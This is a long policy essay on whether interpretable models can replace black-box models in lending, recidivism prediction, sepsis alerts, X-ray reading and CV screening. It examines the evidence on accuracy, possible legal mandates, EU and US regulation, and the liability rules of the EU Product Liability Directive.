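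They add that an accurate readable model may exist without anyone being able to find it. Suppose the perfect lending rule is to refuse anyone who meets all the conditions on any one of three lists. A person could easily read that rule, but no program can always find such a rule in a reasonable time unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. A program can quickly learn an equivalent rule made of combinations of three conditions, but 20 yes-or-no facts give up to 64,000 combinations to choose from. Real cases are often easier than these worst cases. Rudin reports that CORELS needed less than a minute to prove that its rule list for Broward County was the best one.

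### Rearrest and credit

The best-known evidence concerns COMPAS, a tool for predicting recidivism. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a weighted sum of two facts about a defendant predicted about as well as COMPAS, which uses 137. According to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018), the two facts were age and number of previous convictions, and the sum was right 67 percent of the time. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* gives 65 percent for COMPAS. It also reports that Dressel and Farid asked 400 people online to judge 50 short descriptions of defendants each, and that these people were right 62 percent of the time.

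Together with the four-line CORELS list, this is strong evidence that most of the COMPAS questions add little to the prediction. It is weaker evidence about black boxes in general, because COMPAS is secret but probably simple, and matching it does not show that a short rule can match a complicated model. Better evidence comes from studies Rudin cites, in which standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones predicted rearrest about equally well for several crime types and definitions. Every method here is wrong about a third of the time, as one would expect if noise limits the accuracy of them all.

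The closest evidence for the refused loan comes from a 2018 competition held by the American credit-scoring company FICO. FICO told entrants to build a black box that predicted which borrowers would default, and then to explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well on these data, which the organisers had apparently not thought possible. Her team submitted an additive model instead of a black box and won the FICO Recognition Prize. But this was only one dataset, and a credit bureau with hundreds of inputs and millions of files might get a different result.

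### Benchmarks on tables

Comparisons across many datasets give more mixed results. *XNNTab* (2025) tests three black boxes and three models that it classes as fully interpretable. One of the interpretable models is the paper's own, a neural network with an added component that separates the network's internal activity into features people can try to name. The scores below are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The dataset codes come from the paper.

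| Dataset | Best black box | Better of logistic regression and a decision tree | XNNTab's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD | 0.815 | 0.787 | 0.795 |
| CH | 0.751 | 0.735 | 0.752 |
| CR | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.700 |
| SB | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.948 |
| CO | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.878 |
| GE | 0.638 | 0.448 | 0.634 |
| CA | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.955 |

The familiar readable models lose less than 0.03 on three datasets but 0.19 on GE, where XNNTab's network recovers nearly all of the loss. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on what counts as interpretable. A loan applicant can add up a five-line card, but someone would have to test whether each feature in XNNTab's network matches its name, as with the image networks described earlier. The comparison may also understate how well readable models predict, because it includes no explainable boosting machine.

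Weak competitors of this kind seem to be common. Billa (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, complains that most benchmarks focus on general-purpose methods, and compares 16 interpretable models with one another on a large public collection of datasets. Developers who do not know which interpretable model suits their data may pick a poor one and blame interpretability for the worse predictions. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, dispute the assumption that black boxes predict better, and evaluate newer additive models.

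*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews two further comparisons. In the first, on 16 classification tasks from drug research, combinations of many models were more accurate than short trees and rule lists, though the loss of accuracy from using a readable model was limited. The second, on real public-policy problems, found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and found that the interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain.

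Newer black boxes for tabular data include tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which are large networks that developers train in advance on a great many tables. Such a network can take in a new table of past cases and predict further ones without being retrained. Because it has already learned from other tables, it could matter most for small datasets, where a readable model would otherwise have its best chance of predicting better than a black box. A study that compares points cards only with boosted trees may therefore miss the strongest black box available.

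*Beyond IID* (2026) examines how widely these networks can be relied on. Other researchers are trying to make the approach readable. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) uses local linear models, which are weighted sums that apply only to cases similar to the one at hand. An applicant could check such a sum herself, but another applicant's sum might have different weights, and both might ask why the weights differ.

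### Images, free text and long medical records

The case for readable models is much weaker when the data are not already meaningful facts. Rudin accepts that large neural networks brought major gains in recognising images. Free text is also difficult for readable models. A points card that awards a point when a doctor's notes contain the word "infection" would also award it for "no sign of infection". A long hospital record adds thousands of measurements taken at irregular times. Large networks learn useful combinations of pixels, words or measurements, which a short rule would need to be given as inputs.

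Rudin replies that developers can build some interpretability into the network. The networks that compare a bird with patches of training photographs were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from, so a limited kind of interpretability can come with almost no loss of accuracy. But people can follow only the last part of that calculation, so the result doesn't show that a hospital could replace its X-ray software with a model doctors can follow from start to finish.

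Another approach is to extract facts from the raw data first. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text trouble tickets and accounts of cables going back to the 1890s. The most accurate models the team found used a few meaningful inputs, which the researchers had refined over several rounds.

A hospital could likewise use a network to detect whether an X-ray shows fluid in the lungs, then enter the result on a points card. The network would still be a black box, but a doctor could check its answer against the image. The card would leave out anything else in the image that predicts illness but that nobody had thought to name.

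### Simple rules and disadvantaged groups

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that simplicity can itself work against a disadvantaged group. People often defend readable models by arguing that unfairness is easier to spot in them. A simple rule, as the paper defines it, sorts people into categories by some of the facts about them, ignores the rest, and gives everyone in a category that category's average score. Short decision trees and models that drop some of the inputs both do this.

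Suppose 200 loan applicants look identical on a bank's points card, which ignores savings. In every group, people with savings repay 90 percent of the time and people without savings 70 percent.

| | With savings | Without savings | Average repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged group (100 people) | 60 | 40 | 82% |
| Disadvantaged group (100 people) | 30 | 70 | 76% |

The card gives all 200 a repayment chance of 79 percent. If the bank can make only 30 loans, it has to choose at random, and about 15 go to the disadvantaged group. A more complicated rule could rank the 30 disadvantaged applicants with savings first. They would get all 30 loans, and 90 percent of them would repay. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, under their assumptions, any simple rule can be replaced by a more complicated one that does at least as well on both repayment and the disadvantaged group's share of loans,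 however many loans there are, and better on both for some number of loans.

Their other result is that the simple rule gives the bank a new reason to discriminate. When the bank uses only the card, it gains from knowing who belongs to which group, because the advantaged group repays 82 percent of the time and the disadvantaged group 76 percent. It would gain nothing from knowing this if it already knew who had savings.

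They see a parallel in laws that stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. In a large field experiment, the racial gap in callbacks grew after such laws took effect. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see applicants' records relied more on race.

The proof assumes that group membership makes no difference once all the other facts are known, and that the better the facts, the more overrepresented the advantaged group is among the people who have them. It also assumes that each category's score is its true average, so it leaves out the errors that complicated models make when data are scarce. The proof does not cover every readable model. For example, an additive model that keeps all the inputs need not put different people in the same category.

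The most important limit is that the better rule ranks disadvantaged applicants with savings above advantaged applicants with exactly the same finances, which the law may forbid if the groups are, say, races. If the bank instead adds savings to the card for everyone, it will choose its 30 borrowers from the 90 people with savings. Repayment improves, but only about ten of the borrowers will be from the disadvantaged group, down from 15. The theorem is a good objection to assuming that simple rules are fair, but it doesn't show that a bank that replaces its card with 500 trees will treat disadvantaged applicants any better.

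### What half a percentage point costs

Suppose a bank makes 200,000 loan decisions a year, and its points card has an error rate half a percentage point higher than the best black box's. Using the card, the bank makes 1,000 more wrong decisions a year, refusing some people who would have repaid and approving some loans that go bad.

If the black box is wrong 20 percent of the time, it makes 40,000 errors a year and the card makes 41,000. A bank might reasonably call that 2.5 percent increase small, but with a sepsis alert, some of the 1,000 extra errors could cause deaths. Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of error has become more common, so the hospital should ask for separate counts of missed cases and false alarms.

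Many tests include too few people to detect a gap of this size. If two models make different predictions for 5 percent of people, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference in the models' accuracy is about 1.96 × √(0.05/n), where n is the number of people in the test.

| People in the test | Margin of error | The same margin over 200,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±1.4 points | ±2,800 errors |
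| 6,907 | ±0.5 points | ±1,100 errors |
| 50,000 | ±0.2 points | ±400 errors |

The middle row has as many people as the Broward County data used for the CORELS list. A finding of "no significant difference" on 1,000 people is equally compatible with a card that makes 2,000 more errors a year and one that makes 2,000 fewer. A bank has enough past cases to test whether its own card is half a point less accurate than a black box, and it should do so.

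### Whether finding errors makes up for the loss

A readable model could still make fewer errors in use if people find and fix its faults sooner. Suppose a fault in the bank's model causes 4,000 wrong decisions a year. If readability lets the bank find it three months earlier, that prevents 1,000 errors, as many as the half-point gap adds in a year. If such a fault turns up only once every five years, the bank is better off with the black box.

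The benefit of readability is most plausible for faults that ordinary testing cannot reveal, such as the pneumonia models' rule that asthma lowered the risk of death. That rule would have improved scores on a benchmark, so a black box's lead on past data can overstate how well it would do in use. Readability saves much less time when testing does reveal the fault, as with a model that misjudges young borrowers.

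Rudin describes a failure during the 2018 California wildfires, when Google was displaying air-quality ratings from a company called BreezoMeter. The company's model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were reporting ash on their cars. Outsiders could not find out what had gone wrong because the model was proprietary. The example supports openness more clearly than simplicity, since nobody outside the company knows whether a simpler model would have avoided the mistake.

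Rudin's strongest evidence is the New York grid project. On a fixed dataset, the methods differed by at most 1 percent. Reading the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements, because the team corrected errors in the data and discovered that some of its assumptions were false. But Rudin does not quantify those improvements or compare her team with one that used a black box and tested it carefully. The experiments with apartment prices measured whether readability helps people correct errors and found no benefit, but they did not test experts.

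A bank could run a more useful test itself by building a readable model and a black box of about equal accuracy, planting the same ten faults in the data used to train each, and giving two teams of its analysts a week to find them. Both teams should be allowed to run any tests they like, since a bank that bought the black box would test it too. The bank could then multiply the difference in faults found by the number of errors each fault causes, and compare the result with the 1,000.

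## Whether the law can require interpretable models

If a points card predicts as well as 500 decision trees, the loan applicant is better off with the card. But the bank may still use the trees, because a supplier already sells them or because nobody at the bank has tried to build a card. In 2019, Rudin suggested two possible laws that would change this.

The stronger of two possible laws would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. Rudin suggests that selling a black box then could count as false advertising. That would apply only if the seller had claimed that its model predicts better, which a cautious seller would avoid doing. The weaker law would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are. They would then have to try some of these methods, and would risk criticism if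 they did so carelessly.

Rudin thinks the stronger law could stop companies from selling models that predict rearrest, and possibly credit-scoring models. She warns that if it applied too broadly, companies might abandon uses of machine learning that would benefit society. Neither law would ban a black box that predicts better than interpretable models. She accepts that some high-stakes uses may need a black box, though she had not come across such a case in her own work.

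In *The Right to a Glass Box*, Garrett and Rudin (2024) argue that statutes should require interpretable models for most police investigations, and that judges should presume that any AI used in a criminal case must be interpretable. To overcome that presumption, the government would have to show something like a compelling state interest, such as national security.

Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a newer paper in which Garrett applies the argument to government decisions about people's liberty or property. One of his examples is Francisco Arteaga, whom police arrested for robbery after facial recognition software matched him to surveillance footage. Arteaga spent nearly four years in jail before trial while he fought for information about the software. Arteaga's case supports disclosure and testing more clearly than interpretability, because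 he asked which program and database the police had used and how the program worked. Those answers would have helped him even if nobody could trace how the software produced the match.

### The case for a mandate, premise by premise

The argument for an interpretability mandate runs as follows:

1. Deciders owe people the true reasons for high-stakes decisions about them.
2. Post-hoc explanations cannot guarantee true reasons.
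3. Interpretable models can.
4. The cost of using interpretable models is acceptable.
5. So the law should require interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

Taylor, who would judge automated decisions mainly by their outcomes, rejects premise 1. London also rejects it, at least for medicine, where he compares an accurate model to a drug that works for unknown reasons. Their position is much more convincing for the sepsis alert than for the refused loan.

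*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) defends premise 2 by arguing that post-hoc explanations have no formal relationship to the reasoning that produced the output. Wachter and colleagues would disagree, since a bank can check a counterfactual explanation before sending it. The premise is therefore weak for an applicant who only wants to know how to qualify, but stronger for one who wants to contest a refusal when the bank has chosen how to explain it.

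In the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see a model's weights were no better at correcting its mistakes. This casts doubt on premise 3, but the premise requires only that true reasons be available, and an applicant can take them to an adviser. Rudin mentions that interpretable models can also help the people making decisions. COMPAS scores don't account for the seriousness of the current crime, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge with a readable scorecard would see that this factor was missing and could consider it separately.

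Premise 4 is the most directly disputed. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) analyse a regulator that can learn only a limited amount about a lender's model. They show that restricting the lender to fully transparent models is inefficient when the lender's aims are close enough to the regulator's and the best possible model is complex enough. The regulator does better to allow the complex model and audit it for the specific problem that concerns it, such as racial disparities or too many false positives. Explanations of the model's average behaviour are generally poorly suited to such audits. In a test on consumer lending, complex models regulated in this targeted way outperformed simple, transparent ones.

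That is good evidence that a mandate can have a significant drawback in lending. But an audit of a bank's overall results does not give a refused applicant the reasons for her refusal, so someone who accepts premise 1 could accept this finding and still prefer the card if the loss were small. The finding also depends on the first condition, so it may not apply to a lender that earns more from late fees than from interest, whose aims may be too far from the regulator's.

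Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if a regulator can tell which models are interpretable. *Transparent AI* (2025) finds that most regulatory documents do not specify how to evaluate explainability or which measures to use. This gap is a bigger obstacle to a mandate than any of the philosophical objections, and the choice between possible laws depends largely on how they deal with it.

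### Innovation, trade secrets and worse human deciders

Companies will object that a mandate would discourage innovation. R Street's *When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability* argues that transparency rules for every use of AI would stifle competitiveness. It makes an exception for criminal justice, because a government can set terms for its own suppliers just as a company can decide to use open-source software.

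Rudin suggests that a government could pay developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and then release it to the public. This would suit courts and welfare offices, which could share one model. It would suit credit bureaus less well, but they may not need it, because they sell information about borrowers as well as a formula. Competitors who copied the formula would still lack the payment records to put into it. SCHUFA, for example, published its points and still sells scores.

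Suppliers that depend on a secret formula have more to lose. A Pennsylvania appeal court rejected a defendant's request to have independent scientists review DNA-matching software, reasoning that the company could not market the software if it were available for free. Garrett and Rudin reply that governments should not reward secrecy unless the secret product performs substantially better than interpretable alternatives. They add that researchers and public bodies can build such alternatives themselves. Their examples include a short screening form for predicting domestic violence and a scoring system to reduce unnecessary police stops in New York.

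This is a good reply for simple risk scores, but some of their other examples need a different remedy. When a program is secret but not especially complicated, like New York City's DNA program, a court order to disclose the code may achieve most of what requiring an interpretable model would.

A third objection is that banning black boxes would return decisions to people who are worse at making them, such as a parole board with vague worries about public safety. Garrett answers that governments can use a tested interpretable model instead. That works for predicting rearrest, where a four-line list does about as well as COMPAS, but familiar readable models did much worse on some of the tables in the benchmarks described earlier. *AI and Criminal Procedure Rights*, a statement to the US National Institute of Justice, therefore goes too far when it says that research shows "nothing will be lost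 in performance" if the law requires transparency. A mandate needs an exception for tasks where the only alternative to a black box is a less reliable person.

### How near existing law comes

Article 13 of the AI Act requires that deployers be able to interpret a system's output, but it does not prescribe a type of model. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment requires an explanation however complex the model is. Writing about the draft Act, Garrett and Rudin hoped that further rules would require that the factors the system used in a particular case be known, and would not allow post-hoc explanations alone.

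The French Constitutional Council came closer to a mandate in 2018. A new law let public authorities make some individual decisions by algorithm alone, and the Council upheld it in decision 2018-765 DC because of the following safeguards:

- The authority must tell the person that it used an algorithm and, if she asks, describe its main characteristics. If it cannot do so without revealing a protected secret, it may not decide by algorithm alone.
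- The person can appeal, and the authority may not rely on the algorithm alone to decide the appeal.
- The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.
- The authority must control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled her case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation therefore cannot be the sole basis for a decision.

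Suppose a French welfare office stopped benefits automatically using a model made of 500 decision trees, like Rotterdam's. The trees stay the same until someone retrains them, so the limit on self-revising algorithms would not apply. But the office would still have to explain each case in detail, which would be difficult even with full access to the model. If taken seriously, the Council's reasoning could therefore exclude many models that never revise themselves, though it covers only decisions that public authorities make without any official taking part.

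In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided in 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered software that checks airline booking data for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The EU directive on passenger data lets authorities compare the bookings with "pre-determined" criteria. The court held in paragraph 194 that this word rules out machine learning that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review, as *A Directive altered beyond recognition* recounts.

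The judges gave a broader reason in paragraph 195. Because such technology is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program flagged a particular passenger, which could deprive her of an effective remedy in court. The right to that remedy comes from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so a lawyer could use the same reasoning against an opaque model in another field. But the judges were interpreting one directive and wrote only that the opacity "might" have this effect. They also allowed authorities to initially withhold the exact criteria from the passenger, as long as she understands enough about how the criteria work to decide whether to sue. If she sues, the court must be able to examine the criteria, and so must she unless state security is at stake.

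Neither ruling forbids a model for being complicated. A bank could satisfy the limits on self-revision by freezing its 500-tree model and having an employee approve every new version, but this would not help the applicant understand why she was refused.

US bank regulators take a softer approach. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, replaced guidance from 2011. In it, the agencies treat complexity as one source of risk and expect more rigorous testing of models that are complex or important to the bank. To check that a model's design is sound, a bank can use "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". A bank could therefore compare its black box with a points card as part of its ordinary checks.

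The guidance does not oblige a bank to do so. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI and AI agents. It also defines model risk as the risk of adverse financial consequences, and wrongly refusing an applicant may cost the bank very little. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the agencies also withdrew their 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. According to KPMG (2026), the agencies plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative ones, so they may add rules later.

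### A precedent from US lending

Rudin's stronger law would make a model's legality depend on whether a better alternative exists. American lending law used a similar test for almost fifty years. From 1977, Regulation B recognised an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law without meaning to discriminate. If a practice disproportionately harmed a protected group, the lender had to show that the practice met a legitimate business need. Even then, the practice could be unlawful if the lender could reasonably meet that need just as well in a way that had less disparate effects.

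Suppose a bank's model approves 60 percent of white applicants and 42 percent of Black applicants. Another model loses the bank no more money and approves the same share of white applicants but 50 percent of Black applicants. Under the effects test, the existence of this second model, called a less discriminatory alternative, would be a strong argument against keeping the first. Large Rashomon sets are a reason to expect such alternatives to exist, just as they are a reason to expect interpretable models to exist.

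The precedent shows that lawmakers can write a rule of this kind without defining the perfect model in advance, but it also shows two weaknesses. The regulation did not specify how much accuracy a bank had to give up before an alternative no longer worked "as well". The test was also based on employment cases, in which the person suing has to identify the alternative. A refused applicant could not easily do that, because only the bank has the data needed to build one.

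Searching for an interpretable model and searching for a less discriminatory one may also lead to different models. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's work suggests that the less discriminatory model may be more complicated, so a bank that looked only for an interpretable model could end up with a larger gap in approvals between groups. A law that requires either search should require the bank to report the results of both.

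The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the effects test from Regulation B in a rule published in April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. The regulation now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for the test. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that lenders still may not deliberately use neutral-looking facts as proxies for race or another protected trait. But a bank that does not intend to discriminate now has much less reason under the regulation to look for a fairer model.

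Some reasons remain. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), by the consumer advocacy group NCLC, notes that people can still bring such claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and over other loans under some state laws. A fair-housing group has sued to overturn the new rule. The notices that tell applicants why they were refused have not changed.

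The Bureau justified the repeal by arguing that the test had never been in the statute. NCLC disputes this, citing decades of decisions by courts and regulators. Whoever is right, legislators who want a lasting duty to compare models should write it into the statute, because a later regulator could reverse a duty that exists only in a regulation.

### Four ways to write the rule

Legislators could ban black-box models outright for listed decisions, ban them unless the deployer shows that they outperform interpretable models, require deployers to publish a comparison of the two, or give deployers of interpretable models an advantage in court.

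| Design | Who defines "interpretable" | Who searches for an alternative | How a regulator checks | Easiest evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | The legislature or regulator, for each type of decision | The deployer, or it stops using a model | Recalculates recorded decisions | Feed an opaque score into a short rule |
| Ban unless there is a performance gap | The regulator | The deployer | Repeats the comparison on cases the deployer has not seen | Build a poor interpretable model |
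| Duty to test and publish | The deployer, unless the regulator does | The deployer | Inspects the tests and repeats a few | Choose a flattering measure of performance |
| Liability advantage | The court, after someone sues | Either side's experts | Usually does not; the court decides | Use an inaccurate model that is easy to read |

The definition of "interpretable" matters most under an outright ban, because a model that fails it becomes illegal. The regulator would need a separate definition for each type of decision. For loans, it could give a trained adviser the model, a calculator and ten recorded applications. The model would pass if the adviser could work out each score within ten minutes and say which facts would change the decision, and if applicants could recognise and check every input. The last condition would exclude a one-line rule based on a secret credit score.

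An inspector can easily check such a model by taking a hundred decisions from the bank's log and redoing the sums. Verifying what a large network does is much harder. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), a central problem for regulation is whether interpretability can support credible claims that a model contains no dangerous mechanism. The paper calls this problem largely unsolved, even for models whose details are public.

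An interpretable model can still leave an important choice unexplained. The First Step Act, a US law of 2018, required a new risk assessment for federal prisoners, with outside review and yearly validation. Garrett and Rudin complain that the law did not require an interpretable model or define high, medium and low risk, and that the developers did not justify their thresholds. A law requiring interpretable models for loan decisions should therefore also require the bank to justify its cut-off of 65 points.

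The second design comes closest to Rudin's stronger proposal, but nobody can prove that no equally good interpretable model exists. Even RiskSLIM, which searches for the best short points card, could not rule out a much better card for one dataset. So the law would have to accept a search of a specified size, such as four approved methods and a minimum number of hours of work by a qualified analyst.

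A law requiring interpretable models would also have to say who loses when a test comparing the models is inconclusive. For example, a bank's black box might be 0.8 percentage points more accurate than its best points-based scorecard in a test, with the two models giving different predictions for 5 percent of people.

| People in the test | Likely range of the true gap | Any gap shown? | Gap above half a point shown? |
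|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.6 to 2.2 points | No | No |
| 10,000 | 0.4 to 1.2 points | Yes | No |
| 50,000 | 0.6 to 1.0 points | Yes | Yes |

A lender with 1,000 test cases can't prove that its black box is more accurate than the scorecard, and the regulator can't prove from the same test that the scorecard is equally good. The lender must therefore use the scorecard if the burden of proof is on the lender, but can keep the black box if the burden is on the regulator. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reads Rudin as placing the burden on whoever claims that an interpretable model would be less accurate. This seems right for small lenders, since a complicated model is less likely to have an advantage when data are scarce.

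Large lenders have the opposite problem, because they can detect very small differences in performance. With a million test cases, the margin of error falls to about 0.04 points, so a credit bureau could show that its black box was a tenth of a point better than an interpretable model. Rudin's wording, "the same level of performance", might then let almost every large company keep its black box. The law needs to set a minimum gap in performance that justifies using a black box, and half a point would be a reasonable starting point for ordinary loans.

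The easiest way for the bank to avoid the requirement is to build a bad scorecard. A regulator could discourage this by inviting outsiders to submit models and testing them on cases it has kept secret, much as FICO did in its competition. The lump sum that Rudin suggests could be the prize. Outsiders would need training data that nobody could use to identify the borrowers. Detailed loan files are difficult to anonymize, so the regulator might have to let outsiders work on its own computers.

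A duty to test models and publish the results avoids the risk of banning a useful model. It works best when readers of the results can choose another product. A hospital might refuse to buy sepsis software that does no better than a free scorecard, but a loan applicant cannot choose which credit bureau her bank uses. The regulator should specify the measure of performance, because a company that can pick among ten measures will probably find one on which its black box looks good.

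The fourth design changes what happens after harm. For example, a court could presume that an opaque model was at fault unless the company proves otherwise, and apply the usual rules to an interpretable one. One reason for this is Rudin's observation that a prisoner may serve years too long because of an error in his score, while the company that built the model loses nothing. She compares such companies to the agencies that rated mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. A liability advantage for interpretable models would give companies a reason to care about these errors, but only where people are likely to sue. The advantage should also depend on accuracy, or a hospital could protect itself by using a readable scorecard that misses most of the patients it is meant to identify.

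### Loans, alerts, scans and CVs

Loan scoring is the best candidate for a law that bans black-box models unless they are proven to perform better than interpretable ones. The data are mostly facts that people can recognise, points-based scorecards already work commercially, and the applicant needs true reasons from a bank whose interests conflict with hers. When a bank buys its scores from a credit bureau, the bureau should have the duty to search for an interpretable model that performs as well, because it has the data. An outright ban would be simpler, but a large bank could make thousands fewer correct decisions a year if interpretable models turned out to be less accurate by a percentage point or more.

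The regulator could require every bureau to publish a comparison in the first year and apply the ban from the second. These comparisons mostly cover people who received loans, because nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid, so neither model's accuracy for refused applicants is certain.

The hospital should not face an outright ban, because if it had to turn off its sepsis software before it had a good scorecard, its patients would depend on the nurses' judgement alone. A half-point margin doesn't make sense for the alert either. If the software and a scorecard each raised 1,000 alerts a month, and the software caught 60 cases while the scorecard caught 57, the scorecard would miss three more patients every month, even though the difference might be tiny as a share of all the patients on the wards.

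A duty to test and publish suits the hospital better. The supplier has data from many hospitals and can do the main search. But the second Epic model differs from site to site, so each hospital should repeat the comparison on its own patients. If a scorecard catches as many cases with no more false alarms, the hospital should have to explain why it still uses the black box. A liability advantage would have more effect here than in lending, because a bereaved family has a stronger reason to sue than someone refused a small loan.

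An outright ban on black-box models would in practice ban software that reads X-rays. No points-based scorecard works from pixels, and a hospital could easily show that any model a doctor can follow from start to finish performs worse. A ban with an exception for better-performing black boxes would therefore change nothing unless the regulator accepted a weaker definition of interpretability, such as one that includes networks that compare parts of the scan with examples. If such networks are as accurate for X-rays as they were for identifying birds, suppliers could use them with little loss of accuracy, although doctors still could not see how the network measures similarity.

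The law should require suppliers to test such a network and publish the results before it forces anyone to switch to one. It should also require new accuracy tests when a hospital replaces its X-ray machines, because Rudin warns that new equipment can substantially reduce a model's accuracy. A radiologist can also look at the scan and disagree with the software's output, which gives the patient some protection that the loan applicant lacks.

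Language models that screen CVs fit these designs worst. *AI and Criminal Procedure Rights* calls for interpretable models only for predictive AI, not for language models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says research into the internal workings of large models is not yet mature enough to serve as a compliance tool. An employer therefore cannot just replace the model with an interpretable one that reads CVs equally well.

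A performance test would not settle the matter either, because employers rarely know how rejected applicants would have done in the job. They may instead test the software against their recruiters' past choices. If those recruiters preferred men, a black box that closely copies the preference will score better than a points card that ignores it, and under the law that higher score would be a reason to allow the black box.

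The law could instead let the language model extract facts from each CV, such as years of experience and professional licences, and require a published points card to rank the applicants. The ban would apply only to the ranking. The employer would lose whatever useful information the card leaves out, and would still have to test whether the model makes more mistakes with some groups' CVs than with others'. But each applicant could check the facts the model extracted. If it credited a nurse with two years of experience instead of twelve, the nurse could have the number corrected and the points recalculated.

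## Who must prove what when an AI system causes harm

Giving interpretable models an advantage in court helps only people who sue. They normally have to prove that they suffered damage, that the defendant was at fault or its product was defective, and that the fault or defect caused the damage. Fault means failing to take reasonable care, as a hospital might if it set its alert level without looking at any test results. A defect is a failing in the product itself, and a manufacturer can be liable for one even if it was careful.

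The family of the man who died of sepsis can easily prove damage. Proving that the software was defective is harder, because the model may have produced a score of 27 by mishandling his heart rate, or the score may have been a reasonable estimate from the results available. To prove causation, the family has to show that sound software would have given him a score of at least 29, which is difficult if nobody can follow how the model works. They also have to show that earlier treatment would have saved him, and access to the model would not settle that.

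Suppose 60 of 100 patients like him survive with late treatment and 75 with early treatment. Of the 40 who die after late treatment, an alert would have saved 15, so the chance that it would have saved this man is 15/40, or 37.5 percent. If the family has to prove that it probably would have, they lose even with a perfect explanation of the software. (Some legal systems let families claim for the lost chance of survival instead.)

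### When software is a defective product

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for defective products even without fault. It covers software, including AI systems used over the internet, and treats AI providers as manufacturers. The European Union corrected the start date in May 2026, so it now covers products that first reach the market or enter service on or after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that substantially modifying one after that date may bring it under the new ones.

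Article 6 limits the damage that people can claim for:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner used it only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner did not use for work

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must consider its failure to do so. The directive's recitals give a smoke alarm as an example, and a sepsis alert seems to be the same kind of product.

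That helps the family, but one missed patient does not prove a defect. A 40 percent miss rate would be unacceptable in a smoke alarm, but sepsis is much harder to detect than smoke, and the hospital chose an alert level that it knew would miss some cases. The supplier cannot avoid liability just by printing the miss rate in its manual, because a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. The family also cannot win just by showing that a competitor sells better software.

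The hospital is usually not a manufacturer, so the family would have to prove under national law that the hospital was at fault. The hospital counts as a manufacturer if it built the software or substantially modified it outside the supplier's control. Retraining the model on its own patients' data might count as such a modification, but if the supplier did the retraining or agreed to it, the supplier remains responsible.

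### Getting the evidence

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The family might start with medical records that show clear signs of sepsis at 02:15 but no alert. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees the documents or attends the hearing.

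The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, so the supplier could not simply hand over millions of lines of logs. According to the recitals, evidence includes documents the defendant has to create by compiling what it already has. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Denmark's draft law expressly lets courts order such new documents, while Finland's covers only how existing evidence is presented and rules out fines for refusing.

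Article 9 applies to the defendant, so if the family sues only the supplier and the hospital holds the logs, national law decides whether the hospital has to produce them. The family should also ask the hospital early to preserve its records, because the minimum period for keeping logs under the AI Act is six months, while the family has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable.

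### What a court has to presume

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but eases it with rebuttable presumptions. A court treats a presumed fact as proved unless the other side disproves it.

| The court presumes | If | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A defect | The defendant fails to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires | The supplier withholds its test results |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage | The software lacks a logging function that the law requires |
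| A defect | An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | The program froze and stopped scoring patients |
| Causation | The product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect | The software ignored blood results, and a patient died of untreated sepsis |
| A defect, causation or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that the defect or causation is likely | Experts cannot explain the score of 27, but find that the software missed unusually many similar patients |

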